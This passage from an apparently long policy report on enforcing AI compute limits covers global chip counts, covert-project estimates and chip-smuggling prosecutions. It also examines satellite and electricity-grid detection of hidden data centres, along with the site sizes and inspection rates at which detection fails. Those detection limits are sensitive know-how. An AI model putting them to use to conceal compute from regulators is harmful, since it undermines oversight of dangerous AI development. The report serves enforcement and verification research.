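The count covers sales up to the end of 2025 and is quickly going out of date. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. If the total stock grew at the same rate, it would reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. Shipments of Google's chips alone came to 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page.

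The same page introduces a newer count, based on customs and production data, that tracks where chips are regardless of who owns them. It estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The ownership count puts China's share between 5% and 6%, or about 9% with the median estimate for smuggling added. The two methods cover different periods and measure different things, but their rough agreement is reassuring.

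### How large a hidden project could be

The number of chips whose owners are unknown limits the size of a concealed project. Koopmanschap and Barten start with the 4.5 million chips that Epoch AI did not assign to a named company. They expect that investigators could trace many of these to ordinary owners, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for, and they treat that figure as an approximate limit on the largest hidden cluster.

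The true figure could be far lower, because the missing million is probably scattered among many small owners and would be hard to gather in one place. For comparison, Epoch AI reports that the largest known data centre in mid-2026 had about 700,000 H100-equivalents.

It could also be higher, because the calculation assumes that the companies counted as owners really have their chips and aren't hosting the project themselves. That assumption is reasonable if a rogue company runs the project but poor if a government does, since a government could requisition chips from firms on its own territory. The estimate is also sensitive to small errors in the total. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "other" category, and the correction removed about 1 million H100-equivalents, which is as large as the limit itself.

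Even if the limit is right, it is not very reassuring. At the speed assumed in the earlier worked example, a million H100-equivalents could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, California's threshold, in 28 hours. To rule out such a run over a whole year, an enforcer would have to account for all but about 3,200 of the 20.2 million, or all but one in every 6,300. No count based on revenue can be that precise. The institute's 4,000 chips are 0.02% of the total, too few for such a count to detect. A global count can therefore rule out a secret rival to the largest AI companies much more easily than it can a secret project that breaks the law.

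### The estimate in "AI 2040: Plan A"

The AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about AI, has estimated how much compute a government could hide. Its 2026 scenario "AI 2040: Plan A" recommends that the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The two governments would order chip companies to sell only to licensed customers and would send auditors to check. They would find most existing chips in giant data centres and trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. In *Introducing Plan A*, the blogger Scott Alexander reports the group's estimate that this would locate 98.5% of existing chips.

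The scenario's supplement on covert projects assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal, and that both China's effort and the American tracking are competent. It estimates, with an 80% range, that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or about 0.75% of the roughly 200 million that exist in the scenario at the start of 2029. The median doesn't allow for the chance that the United States finds the project later, and in the branch of the story with a covert project, the project has only about 500,000 H100-equivalents.

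The AI Futures Project's 1.5 million and Koopmanschap and Barten's million measure different things. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure is the part of today's stock that public records don't account for, about 5%, and most of it probably has innocent owners. The AI Futures Project's figure is a forecast of deliberate concealment in a world with ten times as many chips and much stricter tracking. The stricter tracking is a large assumption, since Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling to China alone is about 3% of the world's compute. Members of the AI Futures Project had different intuitions about covert projects while writing the scenario and remain substantially uncertain.

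The table shows what each stock of chips could do at the speed in the worked example. The last column uses Epoch AI's mid-2026 figure for the largest known training run, about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Hidden stock | H100-equivalents | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Time to 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| The institute's order | 4,000 | Almost 10 months | 4 years |
| Covert project in the "AI 2040" story | 500,000 | 2.3 days | 12 days |
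| Koopmanschap and Barten's remainder | 1 million | 28 hours | 6 days |
| "AI 2040" median before detection | 1.5 million | 19 hours | 4 days |

The AI Futures Project expects a covert project to advance slowly, because compute drives progress and the project would have less than 1% of the world's compute. One critic replied that 1.5 million H100-equivalents is enormous in absolute terms and, on some estimates, could match the computing power of more than a million human brains. They disagree about whether danger depends on a project's share of the world's compute or on the absolute amount it has. Legal developers can stay ahead in share by building more data centres, but if the absolute amount matters, that lead gives little protection and the figures in the table are alarming.

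Better algorithms could make a small stock of chips more dangerous. A commenter on the scenario argued that researchers will probably discover a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and that the plan doesn't do enough to stop them from publishing it. Another commenter answered that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on large-scale computing. The AI Futures Project replies that a secret project can learn of new methods but can't copy chips, so the plan holds back research on algorithms while allowing compute to grow.

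Other critics would restrict the supply of chips instead. They worry that if the deal collapsed, governments could quickly turn all the extra data centres to dangerous research. The AI Futures Project accepts that a limit based on compute would be easier to enforce. An enforcer working from purchase records would also have fewer new chips to track each year. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the deal contains no procedures for making decisions, so it is unclear who would decide whether, say, 100,000 missing chips were a violation or an accounting error.

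### What purchase records leave out

Even the best-documented owners reveal little about how their chips are used. The largest technology companies rent chips to customers, train and run their own models, and use AI to choose advertisements and other content. Epoch AI says it doesn't know which of these uses takes the most compute. Tracing a finished model back to the chips that trained it is no easier. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* found no sign of the training hardware for at least 40% of top models.

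Ownership records can also miss the most important users. Epoch AI estimates from OpenAI's power disclosures that the company has the use of about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, but its cloud partners own virtually all of them. An enforcer looking only at purchases would see Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and might conclude that OpenAI had little compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* now estimates use for each leading developer, but it depends on power disclosures, financial filings and analysts' reports, which a secret project would not provide. Rented compute also matters for export controls. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled chips and chips used remotely make up almost half of China's AI compute.

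Chips sold before tracking begins are a lasting problem. A registry that starts with new production would depend on owners to declare the chips they already have, and sales records may identify only a first buyer who has since resold them. These older chips become a smaller share of the total as more are made. If the total kept multiplying by 2.5 each year, today's chips would make up 40% of it after one year and 16% after two. But any chips that went missing before the registry opened would still work.

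## What chip-smuggling cases show

Prosecutions for chip smuggling are the closest thing to a real test of whether purchases and shipments can expose concealment. Prosecutors have to show that restricted chips went to China without a licence, but not that anyone used them for a training run. The cases therefore help to answer whether an enforcer can account for chips, but they provide little evidence of whether it can tell how the owner is using them.

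Smuggling cases are also a fairly easy test of detection, because a smuggler has to deceive sellers, shippers and customs offices, all of which keep records. A developer that bought its chips lawfully and used them for a forbidden run would not have to deceive any of them.

Most of the evidence is still allegation, and the defendants are presumed innocent. One exception is the case of a Houston company that pleaded guilty, along with its owner, to smuggling AI technology out of the United States. The government also seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash in that investigation, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*.

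### Two alleged schemes with plausible papers

Super Micro Computer is an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, a manager in its Taiwan office named Ruei-Tsang Chang, and a broker, Ting-Wei Sun, with conspiring to divert the company's servers to China. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that an unnamed company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction. At least $510 million worth, about a fifth of the total, allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

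The paperwork named the Southeast Asian company as the end user. The first known signal was the size of its orders. As they grew, the manufacturer's compliance staff held back shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Someone must also have wondered where the company would house the servers, because prosecutors allege that Chang helped produce false leases for data-centre space. Because the buyer provides the lease, an enforcer would do better to ask the electricity supplier how much power the site can draw.

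Inspections didn't settle the matter either. The defendants allegedly had non-working replicas displayed for the company's auditors in August 2025 and again for a Commerce Department inspection that December. The evidence prosecutors describe comes mostly from the people involved. It includes the false papers, camera footage of two men preparing the replicas, and encrypted messages about quantities, delivery locations in China and how to mislead the compliance team. Prosecutors filed the charges about three months after the December inspection and up to two years after the purchases began.

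Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) points out that the company is not a defendant. Its chief executive later wrote that the accused had deceived the company too.

The second case concerns Greg Lui, the owner of EarthMade Computer, a technology reseller in California. A grand jury indicted him on 29 September 2026, and the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced his arrest two days later. Lui and others allegedly bought servers in 2023 and 2024 and gave manufacturers documents that named permitted end users and destinations.

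*US man charged in $300 million China tech case* (IANS, 2026) describes one of the orders, from January 2024, for 27 servers that travelled from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. The order was worth about $7.6 million, or about $35,000 a chip if each server held the usual eight, which is an unremarkable price. The source of the payments was more unusual. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that EarthMade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024. Shipping companies don't normally pay for the goods they move, although a forwarder may sometimes do so on a customer's behalf. A bank would have had good reason to ask about sums that large as they arrived.

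The most direct evidence described so far is a March 2024 email in which an alleged co-conspirator told a Malaysian government official that the 27 servers had gone on to a buyer based in China. If that is right, the Malaysian government had a written statement of the servers' destination about 30 months before the charges. It is unclear when American investigators learned of the email, or what first drew their attention to EarthMade.

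### An order that the sellers reported

In a third case, the sellers' checks worked before any chips shipped. In October 2023, Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English allegedly tried to buy 750 servers, 600 of which contained restricted chips, for about $170 million. The paperwork named Thai companies as the buyers, but the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* alleges that the servers were bound for China.

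The Daily Signal, citing the criminal complaint, reports that Nvidia and Supermicro both alerted law enforcement. By February 2024 the purchase appeared to have collapsed. Nvidia told the trade publication CRN that the buyers never cleared its checks and received no processors from it (*US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*). Prosecutors charged the three men 29 months after the order, in March 2026.

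The attempted purchase was enough to make the sellers suspicious. A seller can refuse a customer on suspicion alone, so it can act long before a prosecutor can. But the seller also wants the sale. Supermicro helped raise the alarm in this case, but in the larger one its compliance staff's warnings allegedly had no effect because a board member and a manager were working against them. An enforcer that relies on sellers could require them to report every hold they place on a shipment and every hold they lift, so that a compromised executive could not override a warning without the enforcer finding out.

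### Megaspeed and the Shanghai data centre

Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company, is known to have imported about 50,000 more chips than Nvidia catalogued at its sites. Its stated business was renting out computing, which would explain even very large orders. The US Department of Justice's *JOINT STATEMENT FROM DEPARTMENT OF COMMERCE AND DEPARTMENT OF JUSTICE* (2026), published in November, gives a timeline of the American investigation.

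The Commerce Department opened the investigation in 2024 after detecting suspicious activity, which it has not described, through its own monitoring. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The next month Nvidia stopped selling to the company, and American agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officers and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

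The two departments rarely comment on open investigations. They made an exception for this case because it had attracted so much attention after press reports about Alice Huang's ties to Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November. Without that publicity, outsiders would probably not know that officials first became suspicious in 2024. Other cases may have had early signals that remain secret.

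Greenwood and Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* that Singapore began its own inquiry in February 2025 over suspected false declarations about server purchases. Police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed such offences. However, they warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people. The company says its business is legitimate and lawful.

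On 8 December 2026 prosecutors tied Megaspeed to the Supermicro case. The US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced a revised indictment that adds Shuwei Shao, a Chinese executive, to the charges against Liaw and Chang. Shao allegedly used his own companies to hide that he was ordering servers for Megaspeed and for customers in China. One of those companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). A prosecutor quoted in *CEO linked to Megaspeed charged with conspiring to divert Nvidia chips* (2026) alleged that some of Megaspeed's customers also had military ties. Megaspeed is not one of the three defendants.

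If these allegations are true, the Commerce Department's investigation of Megaspeed did not end the wider scheme. The $510 million of servers allegedly went to China in the spring of 2025, at least four months after the investigation began, although prosecutors have not publicly tied that batch to Megaspeed.

Newer Nvidia hardware has since turned up at a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang and Megaspeed. Bloomberg News found the hardware listed in loan papers, as The Business Times (2026) reported in *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang*. Shanghai Shuoyao had offered equipment at the site as security for a loan of 96 million yuan (about $14 million). Documents submitted to Chinese regulators gave the serial number of a GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips. A second company, Shanghai Kezhan, described another Blackwell server there when it borrowed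 90 million yuan in late 2025. Exporting these chips to China has always required an American licence. Jensen Huang once claimed that such systems were too big to smuggle, since a rack can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms.

A borrower has some reason to describe its collateral accurately, because the lender may inspect it. A serial number is also unusually useful to an investigator. *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bloomberg traced the rack to its manufacturer, Gigabyte. Gigabyte's sales records should identify the first customer, and the investigator could then follow the rack from one owner to the next.

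The loan papers don't establish who broke the law. Either borrower could have bought its equipment from someone else inside China, and a dishonest borrower could pledge a machine it doesn't have. Shuoyao describes its dealings with Megaspeed as ordinary commercial cooperation. The article appeared on 27 November, so it is too early to expect charges.

### From the first signal to charges

The table compares the five cases. Where the date of the first signal is unknown, it counts from the earliest dated purchase.

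| Case | First known signal | Who noticed | Time to charges | Main evidence made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro servers | Fast-growing orders | The manufacturer's compliance staff | Up to 2 years | Messages, false papers, camera footage |
| EarthMade | Unclear | Unclear | 32 months | Email, payments, false papers |
| Thai companies' order | The attempted purchase, October 2023 | Nvidia and Supermicro | 29 months | Sellers' reports |
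| Megaspeed | Undisclosed suspicious activity, 2024 | Commerce Department | About 2 years, for an alleged associate | Orders allegedly placed through other companies |
| Shanghai data centre | Loan papers | Bloomberg News | None announced | Serial number |

The signals came early, but most were visible only to a seller, a bank or an official. The public could see parts of the Megaspeed case in trade records and the Shanghai hardware in loan filings. To support the charges, investigators needed messages, forged papers, footage or seized goods that connected particular people with a particular destination, which a large order alone could not do.

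After a delay of two years or more, prosecution would come too late to stop a concealed training run, though the punishment might still deter others. The institute's 4,000 chips would take almost 10 months to reach California's threshold. If prosecutors charged the institute 29 months after it ordered the chips, it could have waited five months for delivery, completed two such runs and got halfway through a third.

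The comparison is a little unfair to prosecutors, who have to convince a jury and may wait to identify accomplices. A regulator that only wanted to stop a run could act much faster. Nvidia cut off Megaspeed about a month after the Commerce Department asked for its records, and didn't need a conviction to do so. But acting that early means relying on weaker evidence, so some customers who lost their supply would be innocent.

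### Following shipments through public records

C4ADS, the non-profit that found the university contracts, looked for diverted chips without the power to demand records. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) combined Chinese government documents with Southeast Asian trade data and company records. The trade data recorded 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia processors, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

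A shipping record that names a restricted chip and a Chinese destination is a strong lead, but it does not identify the chip's end user. Kondi concludes only that the chips "likely" reached Chinese end users. The company records led to a more tentative finding about Megaspeed, which American news organisations had reported to be Southeast Asia's largest importer of Nvidia hardware, with $4.6 billion of imports from 2022 to 2025. Kondi found a network of ultimate owners who "may have ties" to China, though even proven ties would not show that any servers had reached China.

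The 50 shipments average $268,000 each, slightly less than the price of one of EarthMade's 27 servers. Together they are worth about half a per cent as much as the servers in the Supermicro case. As with the university contracts, the search missed any chips not named in the paperwork, so its totals can't measure how much gets past export controls.

### How much smuggling the cases cover

Estimates of the total number of smuggled chips are far larger than the number in any court case. Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published their study, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*. Epoch AI's more recent median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. It is higher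 partly because it covers several years and uses a different unit.

At about $31,000 each, the price in the MIRI draft, 660,000 H100s would cost roughly $20 billion. The Supermicro and EarthMade cases together involve about $2.8 billion of servers, or a seventh of that. Their share of the computing power could be larger, because the Supermicro servers included newer chips that do more work per dollar.

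These figures don't establish a one-in-seven chance of getting caught, because the charges are unproven and the total is an estimate that could be wrong by a wide margin. Detection also didn't keep most of the hardware out of China. Prosecutors allege that the servers in both cases had already gone there, whereas the sellers who turned away the Thai order stopped the chips from leaving.

### The people available to check

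By mid-November 2026 the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six semiconductor-smuggling investigations, according to the joint statement on Megaspeed. The two departments also reported an eighteen-fold rise in monetary penalties for export-control violations compared with the Biden administration. That rise doesn't show that detection improved, because a few very large settlements could raise the total even if the government found no more violators than before.

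Staff numbers are a better guide to how many suspicions the Bureau of Industry and Security can follow up. Grunewald and Fist reported in 2025 that the bureau had a single export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia. All four cases that have led to charges involve companies or routes in Southeast Asia. In the earlier example of 10,000 buyers, the screen flagged about 204. An officer who visited one flagged buyer a week would need about four years to visit them all.

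More officers would help, but they would also need the host country's cooperation, as American agents had in Singapore. The value of a visit also depends on what the officer checks. If replicas may be on display, an officer will learn more by picking a server at random and asking to see it switched on than by counting boxes and reading labels.

### Why no detection rate follows

These cases can't show what share of smugglers enforcers catch, because they include only the smugglers who were found. The court records would look the same whether the six investigations covered most of the large schemes or only a few per cent of them.

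The cases are also a poor guide to how well any one signal works. If investigators find smugglers by following up suspicious orders, nearly every smuggler they find will have placed one. Smugglers who kept their orders small or had a convincing business are more likely to go undetected, so the known cases overstate how often smugglers place suspicious orders. The cases also include no honest buyers, some of which grew as fast as CoreWeave did. Calculating a signal's likelihood ratio requires knowing how often it appears among smugglers and among honest buyers, and the prosecutions provide only a biased estimate of the first rate.

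Statisticians can sometimes estimate how many cases are missing by comparing two independent searches. Suppose one search finds 10 smugglers and another finds 8, with 4 names on both lists. The second search found 40% of the smugglers on the first list. If it also found 40% of all smugglers, there are about 20. American investigators, Singapore's police, journalists and C4ADS all identified Megaspeed, but their searches were not independent, so the overlap doesn't show that few large smugglers escape notice. C4ADS knew that Megaspeed was already under American scrutiny, and a company importing billions of dollars of hardware is easier for everyone to find than a small trader. Both facts increase the overlap and make the estimated total too low.

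Random inspections would avoid this bias. If the Bureau thoroughly inspected 300 randomly chosen buyers and found no violators, it could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all buyers were violators. That limit is still 20 times the 0.05% rate assumed in the example of 10,000 buyers. The inspections would also take one officer about six years at one visit a week.

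## What satellites, electricity meters and chip sensors can detect

Officers would need fewer visits if they had better evidence for choosing which buildings to enter. Satellites and electricity meters can help an enforcer find undeclared chips. Sensors on the chips, or on a data centre's power supply, can help it check whether owners are using declared chips as they say. Researchers have tested these methods on examples where they knew the right answer, so they could count how often each method failed, which nobody can do with the smuggling cases.

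### Recognising a large data centre from above

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and a large data centre needs bulky equipment to remove it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its catalogue of data centres lists three features that distinguish AI sites in satellite images: cooling equipment, backup generators and substations, which take in power from high-voltage lines. Even low-resolution images from the Sentinel-2 satellites can show land clearing and new buildings. Large sites open in stages over months or years, so an enforcer could notice one long before it was ready for a big training run.

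The cooling equipment also indicates roughly how much computing a site could support. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* says the group measures the chillers and cooling towers in an image to estimate the site's total power, which is typically about 1.3 times the capacity of the computing equipment. An enforcer who saw enough cooling for a 13-megawatt site could then estimate that it could support about 10 megawatts of computing equipment, or roughly 7,000 to 10,000 H100s, depending on how much other hardware each chip needs. The image would not show whether the owner had filled the building.

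Heat can show whether a site is running. SatVu (2025), which sells thermal images taken from space, published a 3.5-metre-resolution image of a bitcoin-mining data centre in Rockdale, Texas. The company says the image shows near-real-time activity in the cooling systems and substations. Such an image could help an enforcer tell a working data centre from an empty shell, but bitcoin machines and AI chips both give off heat. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an official count of 137 cryptocurrency sites in the United States, with more than 10,000 megawatts of combined capacity. Smelters, paper mills and chip factories also use a lot of power around the clock.

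### The size below which satellites miss sites

A classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to identify data centres provides the main public evidence on the smallest sites that satellites can detect. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 H100-equivalents need. It missed all four smaller sites, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

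The sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the true limit could lie anywhere in that range. The 4,000 chips in the institute's order would draw about 4 to 6 megawatts before cooling, which falls within that range. The classifier's usefulness in a national search would also depend on how many warehouses and factories it flags by mistake.

Koopmanschap and Barten explain the limit by comparing the cooling equipment at sites of three sizes. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in about 2,000 square metres but needs tall arrays of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are economical only above 5 to 10 megawatts. Cooling towers are usually on much bigger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 3% of smaller buildings. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the operator can use the same air-cooled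 chillers as a hospital, hotel or supermarket. At 100, the site fits inside a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units, a type found on 43% of American commercial buildings.

The 3% figure is weaker support than it seems, since 3% of several million buildings is well over 100,000. Koopmanschap and Barten argue more convincingly that the towers at a 10-megawatt site stand on the ground in large arrays, whereas an ordinary commercial building has a small unit on its roof. Nobody appears to have counted the small buildings that have such arrays.

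Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on a single study, which shows that sites of that size can be detected but not that smaller ones can't. Intelligence agencies may have better methods. Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that an enforcer cannot rule out an actively concealed site with even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one near the upper end would be difficult to hide.

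Knowing where to look is also harder than recognising a data centre in an image. Epoch AI finds most of its candidates through news, permits and company documents. It told 404 Media, in *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, that some sites are too obscure to appear in any of these, and that the many data centres below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of AI compute. The 100-megawatt threshold is ten times the size at which Clymer's classifier began to fail. Epoch AI added that even a perfect analysis of a building may not reveal who uses it.

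The great advantage of satellites over other instruments is that an enforcer can use them without the suspected country's permission. Aircraft and drones can photograph details a few centimetres across and view a building from the side, but a government can keep them out of its airspace, and they still show only the exterior. Satellites are therefore most useful for an initial search for large sites, which enforcers can follow up with other evidence.

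### Finding small sites through the electricity grid

A project that needs a lot of computing may not need a large building. Simulations in Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) indicate that a developer could spread one training run over many small sites at extra cost. An enforcer would need another way to find those sites, and Parshall examines whether the American electricity grid could reveal them.

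Parshall starts with the smallest site of interest, 16 H100s, which is the largest cluster that the MIRI draft would leave unregistered. A server with eight H100s has a rated power of 10.2 kilowatts but usually runs at no more than about 80% of that, so two servers draw about 16 kilowatts, or 1 kilowatt per chip. Cooling adds 30% to 110%. Parshall assumes 60%, which brings the total to about 26 kilowatts. An American household averages 1.2 kilowatts, so the site uses as much electricity as about 20 homes. Newer chips would reduce the total. An air-cooled server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips does slightly more computing than 16 H100s and would draw about 18 kilowatts.

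A load of 26 kilowatts would be conspicuous in a house, so Parshall considers only commercial and industrial customers. About 943,000 of America's 5.9 million commercial buildings average more than 25 kilowatts, but a small AI site with its own meter would still stand out because its consumption is constant. Of the roughly 492,000 buildings that average more than 50 kilowatts, between about 8 and 3,700 would have similarly constant consumption, depending on which of Parshall's two false-alarm rates is right, and inspectors could visit even 3,700.

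Chips are harder to notice when they share a meter with a much larger electricity user. Parshall assumes that the utility would not notice them if the host used at least five times as much power as the chips. He estimates that about 235,000 American sites are large enough to host 16 chips, but fewer than a thousand could host 2,048. The institute's 4,000 chips would need an even larger host.

Utilities can also look for changes in demand further up the grid. A feeder, the line that carries power from a substation to local customers, has three wires that each carry about 2 megawatts at peak, so a 16-chip site would add roughly 1% to one of them. The meters are precise enough to register that. Parshall compared two on either side of a transformer at the California Institute of Technology, and they agreed to within about 0.02% of the load. The main difficulty is that ordinary customers' equipment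 can mask the chips. At a campus meter carrying about 1 megawatt, everyday equipment caused a jump of 30 to 53 kilowatts about once a day, more than the chips would cause when they started. At night, though, the chips' jump would be seven to eight times the typical background variation.

Subtracting every customer's reading from the reading at the head of their shared line removes much of this background. On the campus network, the same jump then stood out even in the daytime, at five to seven times the typical variation. This method detects changes, so it can miss a site that was already running when monitoring began. Parshall also added recordings of real training jobs to measurements from the grid. Training makes power demand rise and fall in a regular pulse. How often his detector found the pulse ranged from every hour to almost never, depending on the job, the wiring and how much other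 equipment shared the line.

False alarms would be a serious problem at national scale. Parshall set many of his tests to produce about one false alarm a day on each feeder line. The United States has around 200,000 of these lines, so the same setting would produce about 6 million false alarms a month. He calculates that reducing this to one a month nationwide would require a false-alarm rate millions of times lower, and that researchers would need decades of recordings to check such a rate.

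### How many visits it takes to find one hidden site

An enforcer who cannot tell which hosts have hidden chips can still visit some of them at random. Suppose there are N possible hosts and k of them have a hidden site, and inspectors visit n different hosts. The chance that they miss any particular hidden site is 1 − n/N. When k is small compared with N, the chance that they miss all k of them is very close to

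(1 − n/N)^k

For a 95% chance of finding at least one, this has to equal 0.05. Rearranging gives

n = N × (1 − 0.05^(1/k))

To finish within two years, a training run of 10^26 FLOP, California's threshold, would need about 130 sites with 16 chips each. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them among 235,000 possible hosts, inspectors would have to visit 2.28% of the hosts (1 − 0.05^(1/130)). That is about 5,350 visits over the two years, or under 3,000 a year. Parshall notes that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the American workplace-safety regulator, makes about 30,000 inspections a year.

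The number is low because the inspectors only have to find one of the 130 sites. On average, 5,350 random visits would include three hidden sites, which leaves about a 5% chance of finding none. If all the sites were running from the start, the inspectors would have a 50% chance of finding the first one within about six months. A developer who wanted to finish sooner would need proportionally more sites, which would make it easier to find one, so the number of visits needed per year would hardly change.

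Smaller runs need fewer sites, and the table shows how quickly they become harder to find. The first row applies the same formula to the level that the MIRI draft would ban.

| Size of run | 16-chip sites needed | Share of hosts to visit | Visits a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 1 or 2 | 78% to 95% | 91,000 to 112,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 13 | 21% | 24,000 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 130 | 2.3% | 2,700 |
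| 10^27 FLOP | 1,300 | 0.23% | 270 |

Random visits could therefore deter a very large concealed run at a modest cost, but they work less well under stricter compute limits. Deterring a run at the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP would take over 20,000 visits a year, almost as many as the workplace regulator makes. Deterring one at the MIRI draft's limit would take visits to most of the possible hosts.

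These figures depend on several favourable assumptions. They are for the American grid and exclude sites that generate their own power. They also depend on trustworthy grid data, which is a reasonable assumption when a government is looking for a private developer on its own territory, but a foreign government running the project could also control the utility. Finally, they depend on inspectors knowing the size of the sites they are looking for. Parshall estimates that the 10^26 run would take about 6,700 visits a year if they did not. He also leaves open whether inspectors would have the legal power to enter.

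The calculation also assumes that inspectors recognise a hidden site whenever they visit it. If they had only a 50% chance of doing so, they would need twice as many visits. Parshall also tested a simple electricity screen by adding the load of a 16-chip site to real meter records from buildings where he expected such a site to be noticeable. The screen missed between 17% and 26% of the added sites. Putting those buildings back on the list of possible hosts roughly doubles the visits again. With both problems, the 10^26 run would require about 10,600 visits a year, which is still feasible, and the 10^25 run about 96,000, which is probably not.

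The burden of inspections would fall almost entirely on honest businesses. With 130 hidden sites among 235,000 hosts, inspectors would enter about 1,800 buildings for each site they found. Finding a site would not necessarily prove a violation, because the MIRI draft allows a cluster of this size unless it operates as part of a larger one. Inspectors would need the site's logs or network records to show that it was operating with the others.

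*The Closing Window* (2026) suggests other responses to training spread over small sites. Governments could limit the memory in unmonitored clusters, or reduce the clusters' maximum size, though this would require more intrusive tracking. They could also ask internet providers or intelligence agencies to look for suspicious patterns of data transfer. The paper notes that a competent adversary might defeat this internet monitoring.

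### What utilities have found before

Electricity companies already search for hidden loads of about this size. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year from BC Hydro, the province's power company. Parshall estimates from police records that there were some 4,000 sites at the peak, each using 20 to 40 kilowatts, about as much as 16 H100s with their cooling. In the late 2000s, before smart meters, BC Hydro recorded about 430 to 590 thefts a year, perhaps a tenth of the total. It later reported that it had cut theft by more than 80%.

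BC Hydro looked for theft partly by comparing the power that entered each feeder with the amount recorded by the meters of customers on that feeder. The system used about 9,100 measuring points, most of them devices the company already owned. However, it came into use only around 2015, after theft had been falling for about three years, so the smart meters and the analysis of their data probably account for most of the decline. The figures also come from the company itself, and a political opponent disputed them at the time.

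The case is good evidence that a utility can find thousands of small sites when it has a financial reason to look. It is weaker evidence for AI enforcement, because the growers were stealing electricity. Comparing the power sent through a feeder with the total on its customers' meters reveals only power that nobody has paid for, and a developer with a hidden cluster could pay the bill. The utility would then have no reason to investigate unless a regulator asked it to.

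In 2024 the Spanish utility Endesa made about 428,000 inspections and found 71,000 cases of electricity fraud, a success rate of about 17%. Inspectors looking for secret AI training should expect a much lower rate, because Endesa chose many of its targets using data and because electricity fraud is far more common than secret AI training is likely to be.

Such a search can expand to cover more homes. Sacramento's utility lowered its threshold for reporting homes to the police from 7,000 kilowatt-hours a month in 2014 to 2,800 in 2023, according to court filings in a lawsuit against it. The 2023 level, an average of 3.8 kilowatts, is about three times what a typical American household uses, so a large family with electric heating might exceed it. A 16-chip site would use about seven times that 2023 level, so an AI enforcer could set its threshold much higher and leave nearly all households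 alone.

### Readings from inside the chips

A company might declare that a hall in a known data centre only answers users' requests with a finished model, when it is actually training a new one there. Inspecting the code or data would expose the training, but trade secrets too. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tests whether much less revealing information would be enough.

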